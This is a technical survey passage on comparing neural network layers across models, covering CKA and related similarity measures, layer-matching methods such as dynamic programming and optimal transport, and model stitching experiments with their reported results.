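To choose between measures, Kornblith and colleagues devised a test with a known answer. They trained the same network several times from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another copy should be the one in the same position. A measure's accuracy is the share of layers it matches correctly.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested layer matching on ten copies of a 10-layer image network, each trained from a different random initialization, leaving out the final classification layer. Linear CKA matched a layer to its counterpart in another copy 99.3% of the time, while SVCCA was right at most 15.1% of the time. Guessing among the nine remaining layers would be right about 11% of the time.

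The result did not hold as well for transformers. Kornblith and colleagues also tested ten copies of a translation model's encoder, counting its attention and feed-forward parts as separate layers. CCA and SVCCA both did better than linear CKA on activations taken after each part had added its result to the residual stream. This test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of coordinates. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, repeated the test on five copies each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model.

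| Measure | Image network | Translation encoder | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% | 69% | 61% |
| SVCCA | 15.1% | 84.7% | 50% | 44% |
| CCA, squared correlations | 10.6% | 95.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% | 16% | 7% |

On GPT-2, linear CKA picked the wrong layer at least about a third of the time, even though the copies had identical designs. The accuracy figures don't show how far off the wrong picks were, and a miss by one layer matters much less than a miss by ten.

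A variant of CKA that replaces the dot product with an RBF kernel, a similarity that fades with distance, did better on the translation encoders. It reached 98.1% with one setting for how quickly the similarity fades, but only 76.2% and 90.0% with two others, and there is no obvious way to choose the setting for a new pair of models.

Leask and colleagues got 88% and 89% on the two GPT-2 models with a method that never compares coordinates. For each layer, it collects a dictionary of example hidden states, adding one whenever the existing examples reconstruct it poorly. It labels each example with the text and token it came from. The score for two layers is the number of labels their dictionaries share divided by the total number of distinct labels across the two dictionaries.

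None of these accuracies can be computed for networks of different depths, because there are no known correct matches to score against. Layer 10 of a 32-layer network has a counterpart by design in a retrained copy, but not in a 42-layer network. Kornblith and colleagues compared image networks of different depths using CKA and concluded that the extra layers of a deeper network effectively sit between the old ones. That agrees with proportional pairing, but it is an interpretation of the similarity matrix that they had no independent way to check. If retrained copies of one of the networks exist, the test can still rule out a measure that fails on them.

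### Runs of near-identical layers

Picking the highest score in a row makes sense only if the row has a clear peak, and often it doesn't. *Wiring Beats Blending* (Yenugula, 2026) compared two Pythia language models with 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters. Both have 24 layers and were trained on the same data, so the natural match for each layer is the one at the same position. Yet only 3 of the 24 layers scored highest with that layer. Counting from 0, layers 4 to 22 all had CKA scores near 1 with one another, so tiny differences decided which match scored highest.

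The high scores reflect a real similarity in how the two models arrange inputs through most of their depth. When Yenugula replaced the smaller model with an untrained one, the average score for layers at equal positions fell from 0.90 to 0.06. A version of CKA that corrects for small samples gave the same averages. CKA can separate the early, middle and late parts of the models, but not the layers within the middle.

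The same blocks appear within single models. *CAST* (2025) reports that a transformer's CKA matrix splits into early, middle and late groups of similar layers with clear boundaries between them.

Predictability doesn't show which layers to match in the Pythia models either. Yenugula fitted linear maps between layers at equal positions and got an average R² of 0.84 on held-out inputs. Those layers match well, but he didn't fit maps between layers at different positions, and those layers might match just as well.

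Other pairs do have a sharp diagonal. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compared Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems and found the highest CKA scores almost layer by layer, from first to last. It therefore helps to look at the whole matrix before choosing any match. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the inputs shows which of the top candidates are too close to separate.

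### A few large directions can decide the score

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is a form of CCA that weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances. A coordinate that is much larger than the rest in both layers can therefore determine nearly the whole score.

Suppose two layers each represent a text with two numbers. The first number is the same in both layers, the second numbers are unrelated, and all are of similar size. The layers' CKA is then 0.5. If the first number is ten times larger in both layers, CKA rises to 0.9999, although the second numbers are still unrelated.

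Something similar happens in real language models. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) computed CKA between every layer of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B-Base and every layer of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. Scores in the middle of the matrix averaged 0.98. Implausibly, layers 1 to 15 of the smaller model all had their best match in layer 6 of the larger. The largest coordinate was 47 times the median in one model and 57 times in the other.

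When Yang and colleagues removed the largest 1% of coordinates from each model, the best matches moved closer to proportional pairing. But layers 16 to 26 of the larger model were still not the best match for any layer of the smaller one, and the two models' last layers scored only 0.38 when compared with each other. Centring doesn't solve the problem of large coordinates, because subtracting the average removes a large value only if it is the same for every input.

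They also used the original CKA matches to train the smaller model to imitate the larger one's hidden states. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test peaked near 50% after 10 steps and had collapsed by step 20. Proportional pairing led to the same collapse, so the experiment doesn't show that either matching is better. It does show that very high CKA between two layers doesn't make one a good training target for the other. Leaving the large coordinates out of the training target, with proportional pairing, lowered the final score from 11% to 6%, so those coordinates aren't just noise.

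Conversely, changes in low-variance directions barely affect CKA, though a probe may depend on those directions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the distance between the original and the same layer of a retrained copy. With CKA, the damage became detectable only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

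| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

Weighted CCA, which counts some correlations more than others, was the most sensitive to lost information but the worst at matching layers. It put layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of a retrained copy than from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, the copy's layer 7 was closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. By Procrustes distance, it was closer only than layers at least four or five away. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes as the best compromise, and it is a sensible second measure alongside CKA when the aim is to move a probe. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also compares these three kinds of measure, using joined networks as the test.

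The score expected by chance also varies between layers. It can be estimated by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that inputs are paired at random, and computing CKA again. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) did this for vision models paired with language models. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the chance score was highest in the first two layers for every size but one. But in 112 of 136 vision–language pairs, the highest actual score was in the last tenth of the language model. A single chance level for all the scores would therefore be too low for some layers and too high for others.

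### When the measure or the data changes the answer

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, compared layers across pairs of images of the same astronomical objects, with one image from the Hyper Suprime-Cam on the Subaru telescope and the other from a different survey. They gave these pairs to up to 36 pretrained image models and saved each model's activations at successive stages, mostly block outputs but also embeddings and pooled outputs.

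Whether similarity rose with depth depended on the measure. With COSMOS-Web images as the second view, the researchers compared the similarity between the views in the first and last quarters of each network. Measured by how well one image's hidden state could retrieve the other image of the same object, similarity was higher in the last quarter in 81% of models. The share was 58% by mutual k-nearest neighbours (the measure Wolfram and Schein used), 35% by CKA and 29% by Procrustes. Retrieval and CKA would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the depth at which the two views agree most.

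A few high-variance directions seem to explain part of the disagreement between the measures. Removing the first five principal components from the models' final outputs cut CKA to 37% of its earlier value and Procrustes similarity to 68%, but raised the nearest-neighbour score to 128%. A nearest-neighbour matrix is a useful check on a CKA matrix because the same few directions are less likely to dominate both.

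The researchers then compared every stage on one view with every stage on the other. Since the same network processed both images, each map's highest score should fall on the same stage in both views.

| Second view | Objects | Maps with the best match on the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Surveys | 101,619 | 34 of 36 |
| COSMOS-Web | 56,322 | 15 of 31 |
| James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) | 929 | 14 of 36 |

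Across all three surveys, the best match was at most one stage off in 83 of 103 maps. The small number of objects may explain some of the misses for JWST, but results were little better for COSMOS-Web, which had over 56,000 objects. The kind of image probably matters too. These rates don't apply directly to layer matching, where both networks receive the same inputs, but they show that the best match can change with the data even when depth and weights stay fixed. Building the matrix from two different sets of texts would show whether a match between language models changes as easily.

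Duraphe and colleagues also tested whether choosing layers by similarity works well for probes. They trained linear probes for properties such as colour and size on one view and applied them unchanged to the other. They chose the stage either by retrieval or by how well the probe did on separate labelled examples. The stage chosen by retrieval gave a lower R² in all eight comparisons, by 0.06 to 3.62.

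At the final stage, all 31 models showed significant nearest-neighbour agreement between the Subaru and COSMOS-Web views. Probes for redshift, which indicates an object's distance, had an average R² of 0.50 within one view. Across views, R² was negative for every model, meaning the probes did worse than always guessing the average. The researchers fitted no activation map between the views, so the redshift information may still have been present but along a different direction.

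## Choosing a layer map from the similarity scores

After computing a similarity matrix, we still have to choose which pairs of layers to use. The simplest layer map matches each layer to the most similar layer in the other network. Order-preserving alignment searches for the best map that never reverses the order of the layers, and optimal transport divides each layer's matching weight among several layers in the other network.

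A made-up example shows where they differ. The source has three layers (rows) and the target has five (columns). Higher scores mean greater similarity.

| | Deep 1 | Deep 2 | Deep 3 | Deep 4 | Deep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Shallow 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Shallow 3 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

### Best match for each layer

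Taking the highest score in each column matches deep layers 1 to 5 to shallow layers 1, 3, 2, 2 and 3. These scores add up to 3.94, the highest total any map can reach. But the map jumps from shallow layer 1 to layer 3 and then back to layer 2 because of a single score, the 0.78. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, so a map that runs backwards is more likely to reflect noise or superficial similarity than a real match.

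The map also depends on the direction of matching. Taking the highest score in each row instead matches shallow layers 1, 2 and 3 to deep layers 1, 4 and 5, which keeps the layers in order but leaves out deep layers 2 and 3. A quick check is to keep only mutual best matches. Deep layer 2 fails this check because its best match is shallow layer 3, whose best match is deep layer 5.

Best matching can also match many layers to the same one, as it did with layer 6 of the larger model in Yang and colleagues' Qwen3 matrix.

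### Keeping the layers in order

An order-preserving map lets the shallow layer stay the same or rise from one deep layer to the next, but never fall. There are 21 such maps in the example and more than 10²⁰ for networks with 32 and 42 layers, so trying them all is hopeless. Dynamic programming finds the best one by building up totals column by column:

T(i, j) = S(i, j) + the largest T(h, j − 1) with h ≤ i,

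where S is the similarity matrix and T(i, j) is the best total for deep layers 1 to j when deep layer j goes to shallow layer i.

| | Deep 1 | Deep 2 | Deep 3 | Deep 4 | Deep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow 1 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| Shallow 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.32 | 3.06 | 3.66 |
| Shallow 3 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 2.28 | 3.02 | 3.86 |

The highest total in the last column is 3.86, and tracing back the choices that led to it gives the map 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. At deep layer 2, jumping to shallow layer 3 still gives the highest total, 1.68. But a map that jumps there has to stay there, and by deep layer 3 its total is no longer the highest.

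Keeping the order lowers the total similarity by only 0.08 here, about 2% of the best-match total. A much larger drop would mean that the scores conflict with the assumption of a shared order, and the matrix would need a closer look before anyone used the map.

A small loss is weak evidence for a shared order, because the procedure returns an ordered map for any matrix, even a random one. A simple control is to shuffle the rows and run the procedure again. Of the six possible row orders in the example, the true one has the highest total, but two others reach 3.78. With so few rows, the control can't rule out chance, but it is much more informative with 32.

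Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, used a stricter version to merge two image networks of different depths into one. They matched each shallow layer to a different deep layer and kept the layers in order. The first hidden layers of the two networks had to match each other, and so did the last. Among the maps that met these rules, they chose the one with the lowest total 1 − CKA. In the example, this method would match the shallow layers to deep layers 1, 4 and 5.

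To check how much the choice of map matters, they then merged a network with three hidden layers into one with five, both trained on handwritten digits, using each of the ten strictly rising maps. The map their method chose (deep layers 1, 2 and 5) gave 92.5% accuracy when they added layers to the shallower network to equalize the depths. The five other maps that matched the two networks' first layers gave 90.7% to 92.5%, and results varied by about two points between runs. The four maps that mismatched the first layers gave 79.5% to 83.1%.

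So only the first layer clearly mattered, and part of that effect comes from the merging procedure. Nguyen and colleagues add layers that leave positive numbers unchanged but turn negative ones into zeros, so putting one before the first hidden layer damages the input image.

Their test on larger networks provides even less evidence about similarity scores. They merged an 18-layer residual network with a 34-layer one, matching blocks separately within each stage (a run of blocks of equal width). The chosen map gave 65.7% accuracy before further training, against 64.0% for random ordered maps and 62.4% for same-index pairing. After further training, all three were within 0.1 points of one another. But the smaller network has only two blocks per stage, and the rules for first and last blocks fix both of them, so the CKA scores could not affect the map.

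### Anchors and a depth penalty

Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, add a preference for equal relative depth. Their networks classify the items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by passing information along the links. The method first fixes two anchors, pairing input with input and last layer with last layer. It then finds the best path between them through the CKA matrix:

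dp(i, j) = S(i, j) + max{ dp(i − 1, j − 1), dp(i − 1, j) − γ·δ(i, j), dp(i, j − 1) − γ·δ(i, j) },

δ(i, j) = |i/L_A − j/L_B|.

L_A and L_B are the numbers of layers, and γ is a positive constant. The first option moves forward one layer in both networks. The other two move forward in only one network and incur a penalty. At the end, the method keeps only the pairs reached by moving forward in both networks, so each layer has at most one partner and some layers of the deeper network have none.

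The penalty builds in the assumption that proportional pairing is roughly right. A path has to pass the deeper network's extra layers in single steps, and those steps incur the smallest penalty where relative depths are equal. With a large γ, the path follows the proportional line almost regardless of the scores. A map found this way can't be used as evidence that layers correspond by relative depth.

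A small γ causes a different problem. Every step adds a positive score, so replacing a joint step with two single steps adds one more score to the total. Without a penalty, the best path takes no joint steps and yields no matches beyond the anchors. The same happens in the worked example with γ = 1 if the two first layers serve as the starting anchor. With γ = 3, the path pairs shallow layer 2 with deep layer 3 and shallow layer 3 with deep layer 4. It skips deep layer 5, which has a higher score, because a single step onto the final anchor carries no penalty.

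The right γ also grows with depth. For two networks of equal depth L whose neighbouring layers score 0.9, a joint step along the diagonal is chosen only if γ/L exceeds 0.9. This means γ must be above 1.8 for two layers and above 28.8 for 32, so a value tuned on small networks would fail on language models. The plain order-preserving recursion avoids the problem because every map it considers adds up exactly one score per deep layer.

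The experiments hardly test the alignment, since the networks had only two or three layers. When depths differ, at most one layer of the shallower network remains to be matched once the anchors are in place. Bhattacharya and colleagues divided the merged network's accuracy on each original network's specialty by the original network's accuracy on it, and reported the lower of the two ratios. On a citation dataset, one pair of designs scored 0.90 with equal depths but 0.37 and 0.43 when one network had an extra layer. Another pair scored 0.89 with equal depths and either 0.94 or 0.68 with unequal depths, depending on which network was deeper. The researchers blame the large losses mainly on one design, whose layers contain small networks that a linear map can't carry over well, so the losses are little evidence of whether the layers were matched correctly.

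### Splitting layers with optimal transport

Optimal transport treats the layer map as a shipping problem. Each deep layer has a fifth of the total weight to send, and each shallow layer must receive a third. Among all plans that meet these totals, the method picks the one with the highest sum of weight times similarity. For the example, the best plan in fifteenths is:

| | Deep 1 | Deep 2 | Deep 3 | Deep 4 | Deep 5 | Total |
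|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shallow 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Shallow 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Layer 2 of the deep network assigns two thirds of its weight to layer 1 of the shallow network and one third to layer 3, skipping layer 2. The balance requirement prevents any one layer from receiving all the weight, but it doesn't require the matches to follow layer order, so the high score of 0.78 still affects the result.

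Requiring the plan to keep the layers in order would remove that oddity, but it would also make the scores irrelevant, because only one plan is both balanced and in order. That plan fills shallow layer 1 with the first five fifteenths, shallow layer 2 with the next five and shallow layer 3 with the rest. This "staircase" depends only on the layer counts and is a soft form of proportional pairing.

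Transport often produces the staircase even without an order requirement. In the example, the staircase would be the best plan if the 0.78 were below 0.56. In general, it is the best plan whenever pairing any two layers of the shallower network with any two layers of the deeper one in order gives a total score at least as high as pairing them crosswise. Scores that fall linearly with the difference in relative depth meet this condition, no matter how slowly they fall.

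*Transport and Merge* (2026) uses a softer version to merge language models with different designs. It adds a reward for spreading the weight out, which makes the plan quick to compute by starting from exp(S/ε) and rescaling the rows and columns in turn until all the totals are right. A small ε gives nearly the exact plan, while a large one spreads every layer's weight almost evenly. The amount of spreading therefore depends on the choice of ε as well as on the networks.

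### Multi-level optimal transport

Shah and Khosla use optimal transport twice in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*. The inner problem compares two layers by matching their coordinates. The distance between two coordinates is one minus the correlation between their values across the inputs. A balanced transport plan Q minimizes the total distance between matched coordinates, and this minimum becomes the distance between the two layers. The outer problem uses these layer distances to find the balanced plan P that matches layers with the smallest total distance. When both networks have the same depth, P can always be a one-to-one matching.

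Together the two plans predict one network's hidden states from the other's:

X̂_ℓ = L · Σ_m P_ℓm · Y_m · Q_ℓmᵀ,

where Y_m holds the second network's activations at layer m and L is the first network's depth. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual coordinates on inputs the method has not used, averaged over coordinates and layers.

Shah and Khosla tested six pairs of language models on 2,552 prompts, averaging hidden states over tokens and holding out 20% of the prompts. They compared the method with best matching, which uses the same inner distances but matches each layer to the closest one. In a control, they shuffled the rows of P so each layer received the mixture of layers meant for another, and they used the coordinate matching for the new pairs.

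| Models | Multi-level transport | Layers shuffled | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.2 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

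Multi-level transport has the highest score in every row, but shuffling the layers lowers its score only slightly, by 0.048 for the two Llama models and by 0.009 to 0.022 for the other pairs. On average, the shuffled plans keep about 95% of the score, and in four of the six pairs they score higher than best matching.

The method's advantage over best matching thus seems to come more from blending several layers than from finding the right ones. In another control that supports this, Shah and Khosla kept only the layer with the most weight in each row of P, and the score fell below that of the shuffled plan in five of the six pairs. They had expected the shuffled plan to do reasonably well, since it still matches the coordinates as well as possible for each new pair of layers.

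The same control lowered the scores far more on brain scans. Shah and Khosla compared four people who had looked at the same 1,000 pictures, treating seven regions of the visual cortex as layers. Shuffling the regions cut the scores by 40–45%, for example from 0.244 to 0.135. The control can therefore detect a bad layer map when layers differ enough. In the language models, changing which layers are paired affects the scores so little that they only weakly support any particular map.

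The inner problem also suits language models poorly because it matches individual coordinates, while the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary up to rotation. Shah and Khosla also tested a version that fits a rotation for each pair of layers. On two sizes of the image model DINOv2, it raised the score from 0.353 to 0.778, but they considered it too computationally demanding for their main comparison of language models.

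An ordinary linear map predicts much better than multi-level transport. With the best match for each layer, linear maps scored 0.69 to 0.85 on the six language-model pairs, compared with 0.38 to 0.56 for transport. But the layers matched by the linear maps did not form a clear diagonal, so a method can predict well without producing an orderly layer map.

### Whether balance creates the diagonal

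Shah and Khosla emphasize that their plans follow layer order from early to late, although nothing in the method requires this. To measure it, they space each network's layers evenly between 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the plan's average distance from the diagonal. Their language-model plans score 0.83 to 0.96, compared with 0.59 to 0.93 for best matching.

As baselines, a plan that spreads every layer's weight evenly scores about 0.65, and one that sends every layer to the same end of the other network scores 0.50. Best matching with rotation scored exactly 0.50 for all ten pairs of image models, as we would expect if it had matched every layer to a single end layer.

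Balancing a transport plan doesn't guarantee a diagonal. A plan that spreads weight evenly across all layer pairs is balanced, and so is one that matches two networks of equal depth in reverse order. Multi-level transport also produced some plans with no clear diagonal. When Shah and Khosla added rotations, the score for one pair of image models rose from 0.60 to 0.91.

But balance can turn a very faint pattern into a clean diagonal, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the best plan. If scores fall from 0.98 at equal relative depth to 0.97 at opposite ends, transport gives the same plan as if they fell from 0.9 to 0.1. A sharp diagonal can therefore appear even when the layers are nearly interchangeable, and the fact that shuffling them does little harm also suggests that they are.

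The balance constraint also causes some of the spreading. Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers and the 3B model has 28, so each layer of the 1B model must receive 1.75 layers' worth of weight, which has to come from at least two layers. This is partly why one layer of the 1B model corresponds to several layers of the 3B model. It is more informative that those several layers are usually neighbours, though even a faint similarity between layers at equal relative depth could produce this pattern.

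The balance requirement distorts the map when the true correspondence is uneven. In Wolfram and Schein's comparison of the 32-layer Mistral-7B with the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, the early layers matched almost one to one. A balanced map can't reproduce this because it must assign two and a half Llama layers to every Mistral layer. An order-preserving map can, provided it has no depth penalty.

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Hierarchical Optimal Transport*, another version of the same paper, calls the method HOT. In later tests by Sudakov and colleagues, HOT did poorly at retrieving matching prompts but nearly as well as relative depth when moving a probe.

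## Testing a pairing by joining the two networks

Similarity scores don't show whether one network can actually use another's hidden states. Stitching tests this by running the early layers of the source into the late layers of the target. It takes five steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks.
2. Cut the source after layer i and the target after layer j. Keep the source's layers up to i and the target's layers after j.
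3. Place a small connector between the two halves, usually an affine map T(h) = M·h + b.
4. Fit M and b on a set of inputs.
5. Compare the joined network with the intact target on new inputs.

The usual score is relative accuracy. If the intact target classifies 90% of images correctly and the joined network 81%, the relative accuracy is 81/90, or 90%. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, instead report the rise in error, which they call the stitching penalty. In this example, the penalty is 9 percentage points.

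The connector has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. To check for this, researchers replace the source with an untrained network. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty with untrained sources, especially at later layers. But Hernandez and colleagues sometimes got high accuracy when they joined the first layers of an untrained source to an early layer of a trained target, because a connector can largely undo the effect of a few random layers. The control should therefore use the same two depths as the real join.

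### Two ways to fit the connector

Let f_i(x) be the source's hidden state at layer i for input x, and g_j(x) the target's hidden state at layer j. Let G_j stand for all the target's layers after j, and y for the correct answer. Task-loss matching fits the connector so that the joined network gives correct answers:

minimize over T: average of Loss( G_j(T(f_i(x))), y ).

Direct matching fits it so that its output resembles the target's own hidden state:

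minimize over T: average of ‖T(f_i(x)) − g_j(x)‖.

Task-loss matching needs labelled inputs and a separate training run for every pair of layers. Direct matching needs no labels, and with squared distances it is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution. After direct matching, either the remaining distance or the accuracy of the joined network can serve as the pair's score.

A small example shows how the scores can differ. Suppose the target's hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 1 for bright photos and −1 for dark ones. Bright and dark photos are equally common for each animal. The target's later layers use only the first number. The source layer records the animal but not the brightness.

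| Connector | Output for cats | Output for dogs | Joined accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching (one possible result) | (50, 0) | (−50, 0) | 100% | −1,200 |
| Direct matching | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 0.5 |

Task-loss training can push the connector's outputs beyond 1 and −1, because larger magnitudes can make the answers more confident and so lower the loss. Direct matching keeps the outputs in the normal range but can't recover the brightness. Accuracy is perfect in both cases, and only the R² of 0.5 shows that half the variation is missing. A brightness probe would fail with either connector.

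The two layers can have different widths, because M doesn't have to be square. In a transformer, the same connector acts on every token. A convolutional image network has a vector for each position on a grid, and the same connector acts on every position. If the grids differ in size, one has to be resized. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity resize by interpolating between neighbouring positions. Hernandez and colleagues enlarge a grid by copying each position into a block of identical ones, and shrink it with a convolution that combines several positions into one.

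### Early results with networks of the same design

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study when image networks hold equivalent information. Their joined networks often came close to the accuracy of the originals. Lenc and Vedaldi could even swap some early layers between networks trained for different tasks, such as recognizing scenes and recognizing objects.

Two groups returned to the method independently in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks with the same design but different random starts, always at the same layer. With task-loss matching, a 20-layer residual network kept nearly all its accuracy at most layers, and the worst join kept 80%. Direct matching did clearly worse, working fairly well at many layers but failing at several.

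Csiszárik and colleagues got the most reliable results by training the connector on the task loss starting from the direct-matching solution, because training from random starts sometimes got stuck. During this training, the joined network improved while the R² between the connector's output and the target's hidden states fell. They also joined a network to itself and trained the connector to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. The connector therefore doesn't have to reproduce the target's geometry for the joined network to work.

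Bansal and colleagues found penalties of at most about 3 percentage points between copies of a network with different random starts, and at most about 5 points between a network trained with labels and one trained without them. CKA results were inconsistent for the same kinds of comparison. Early layers from networks that were wider, or trained longer or on more data, could even improve the target network. The researchers took these results as evidence that successful networks learn similar internal representations.

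They also argue that stitching is better than CKA at ignoring irrelevant information. If we add 1,000 random numbers to a hidden state, CKA falls, but a connector can discard them. This is an advantage only if the stitching task covers everything we care about. A probe may read information that the task doesn't require, such as brightness in the example, and stitching accuracy won't show whether that information is still there.

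### What a close match guarantees

A good direct match can guarantee a working join, as Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove for squared error. Their bound can be written as

√(joined error) ≤ √(target error) + κ·√(mapping error).

The mapping error is the error left by the best linear map from the source's hidden states to the target's. The constant κ is the largest factor by which the target's later layers can magnify a difference between two hidden states.

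Suppose the target error is 0.04 and the mapping error is 0.01. If κ is 1, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the joined error is at most 0.09. If κ is 10, the limit rises to 1.44, which is too high to be useful. The guarantee also works in only one direction, so a small joined error doesn't imply a small mapping error.

Insulla and colleagues also show that stitching gives no information about the target if only a linear layer remains after the join. The connector and this layer together can act as any linear map from the source's hidden state to the answers, so the result depends only on the source. Joining two networks just before the final classifier therefore amounts to training a linear probe on the source.

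### Distant layers can also be joined

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether accuracy could identify matching layers in networks of different depths. They trained 16 small residual networks with four to eight blocks each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They then used task-loss matching to join each block to every block in all 16 networks, including its own network.

A source layer worked with almost every target layer at the same or a smaller relative depth. For example, a block halfway through the source could feed any layer in the first half of the target, with accuracy close to 90%. The accurate pairings therefore formed a triangle, whereas the researchers had expected a diagonal, with each source layer fitting one target layer or a few neighbouring ones. They found the same triangle between networks with 8 and 16 blocks, in both directions.

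Picking the target layer with the highest accuracy is unreliable because many layers do about equally well. The edge of the triangle is more informative because it marks the deepest target layer that a source layer can feed. That layer is at about the same relative depth as the source layer, which gives some support to proportional pairing, though most of the networks differed little in depth.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. Later layers may still contain everything the target needs for the task, in which case the connector only has to pass on the class. Alternatively, the connector may produce unnatural hidden states that still lead to the right answer. To test the second idea, they measured the distance between the connector's outputs and the target's own hidden states. The distance was usually larger after task-loss matching than after direct matching, but the difference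 was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

### Two identification tests

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks with eight blocks each and ten small vision transformers with twelve blocks each to classify CIFAR-10 images. They ran Kornblith and colleagues' layer-identification test on pairs of networks with the same architecture, and also within single networks, where each layer's best match should be itself.

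| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different copy, ResNet | Different copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, scored by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
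| Random guess | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

Task-loss matching often failed to match a layer with itself, although a connector that leaves the hidden state unchanged would be perfect in that case. Balogh and Jelasity even began training close to this solution, by starting from direct matching. Part of the problem is probably that many layers give close to full accuracy, which produces near-ties like those in the Pythia matrix.

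Direct matching scored by distance did almost as well as CKA on the ResNets, but between transformers no measure found the right block more than 35% of the time. Procrustes distance scored low, so it is a less dependable second check than Ding and colleagues' results suggested.

### Whether the connector produces unnatural hidden states

Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching fails because it creates out-of-distribution hidden states, which are unlike any the target normally produces. To test this, they built a detector for each target layer.

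The detector is a separate network that takes the layer's hidden states as input and learns to classify the images behind them. It gives each class c a score s_c, from which they compute an energy:

energy = −log Σ_c exp(s_c).

The energy is low when at least one class has a high score. They trained the detector to assign low energy to the target's hidden states for ordinary CIFAR-style images, and high energy to its hidden states for unrelated images. They then gave the detector the connector's outputs for ordinary images, which should also have low energy if the connector imitates the target well.

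The result is the probability that a random connector output has higher energy than a random hidden state from the target. A value of 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish the two, and 1 means it separates them completely. With task-loss matching, most pairs of layers scored close to 1, even though the joined networks were usually accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another copy of the network. Some layers received unnatural hidden states even when joined to themselves.

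Direct matching behaved as a similarity test should. The detector could distinguish the connector's outputs from the target's hidden states only when the joined networks had low accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity ruled out resizing as the cause by repeating the test on a residual network whose grids were all the same size.

This is good evidence that task-loss connectors produce unusual hidden states, but it doesn't show how unusual they are, because a detector might be able to separate the two sets using only a small shift in the same direction for every input. The test also doesn't show that the unusual hidden states cause the wrong matches, only that task-loss training produces both.

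Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether each measure tracks how much class information a layer contains. They trained a new linear probe on every block of the retrained copies, then compared the differences in probe accuracy with the differences given by each measure. When direct matching was scored by accuracy, the rank correlation was 0.89 to 0.98 across two designs and three image datasets. When it was scored by remaining distance, the correlation ranged from not significant to 0.98.

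Distance was thus better for finding the corresponding layer, while accuracy better tracked what new probes could learn. The researchers didn't test whether an existing probe would still work after a move. For it to work, the connector must also place the information along the direction the probe reads.

### Networks with nothing in common

The joined networks in these tests at least had the same task. Smith and colleagues, who joined a colour network to a digit network, also showed that task-loss matching can work without a source network. They chose a random vector for each class, added noise to it to create samples, and used a connector to pass the samples to the late layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

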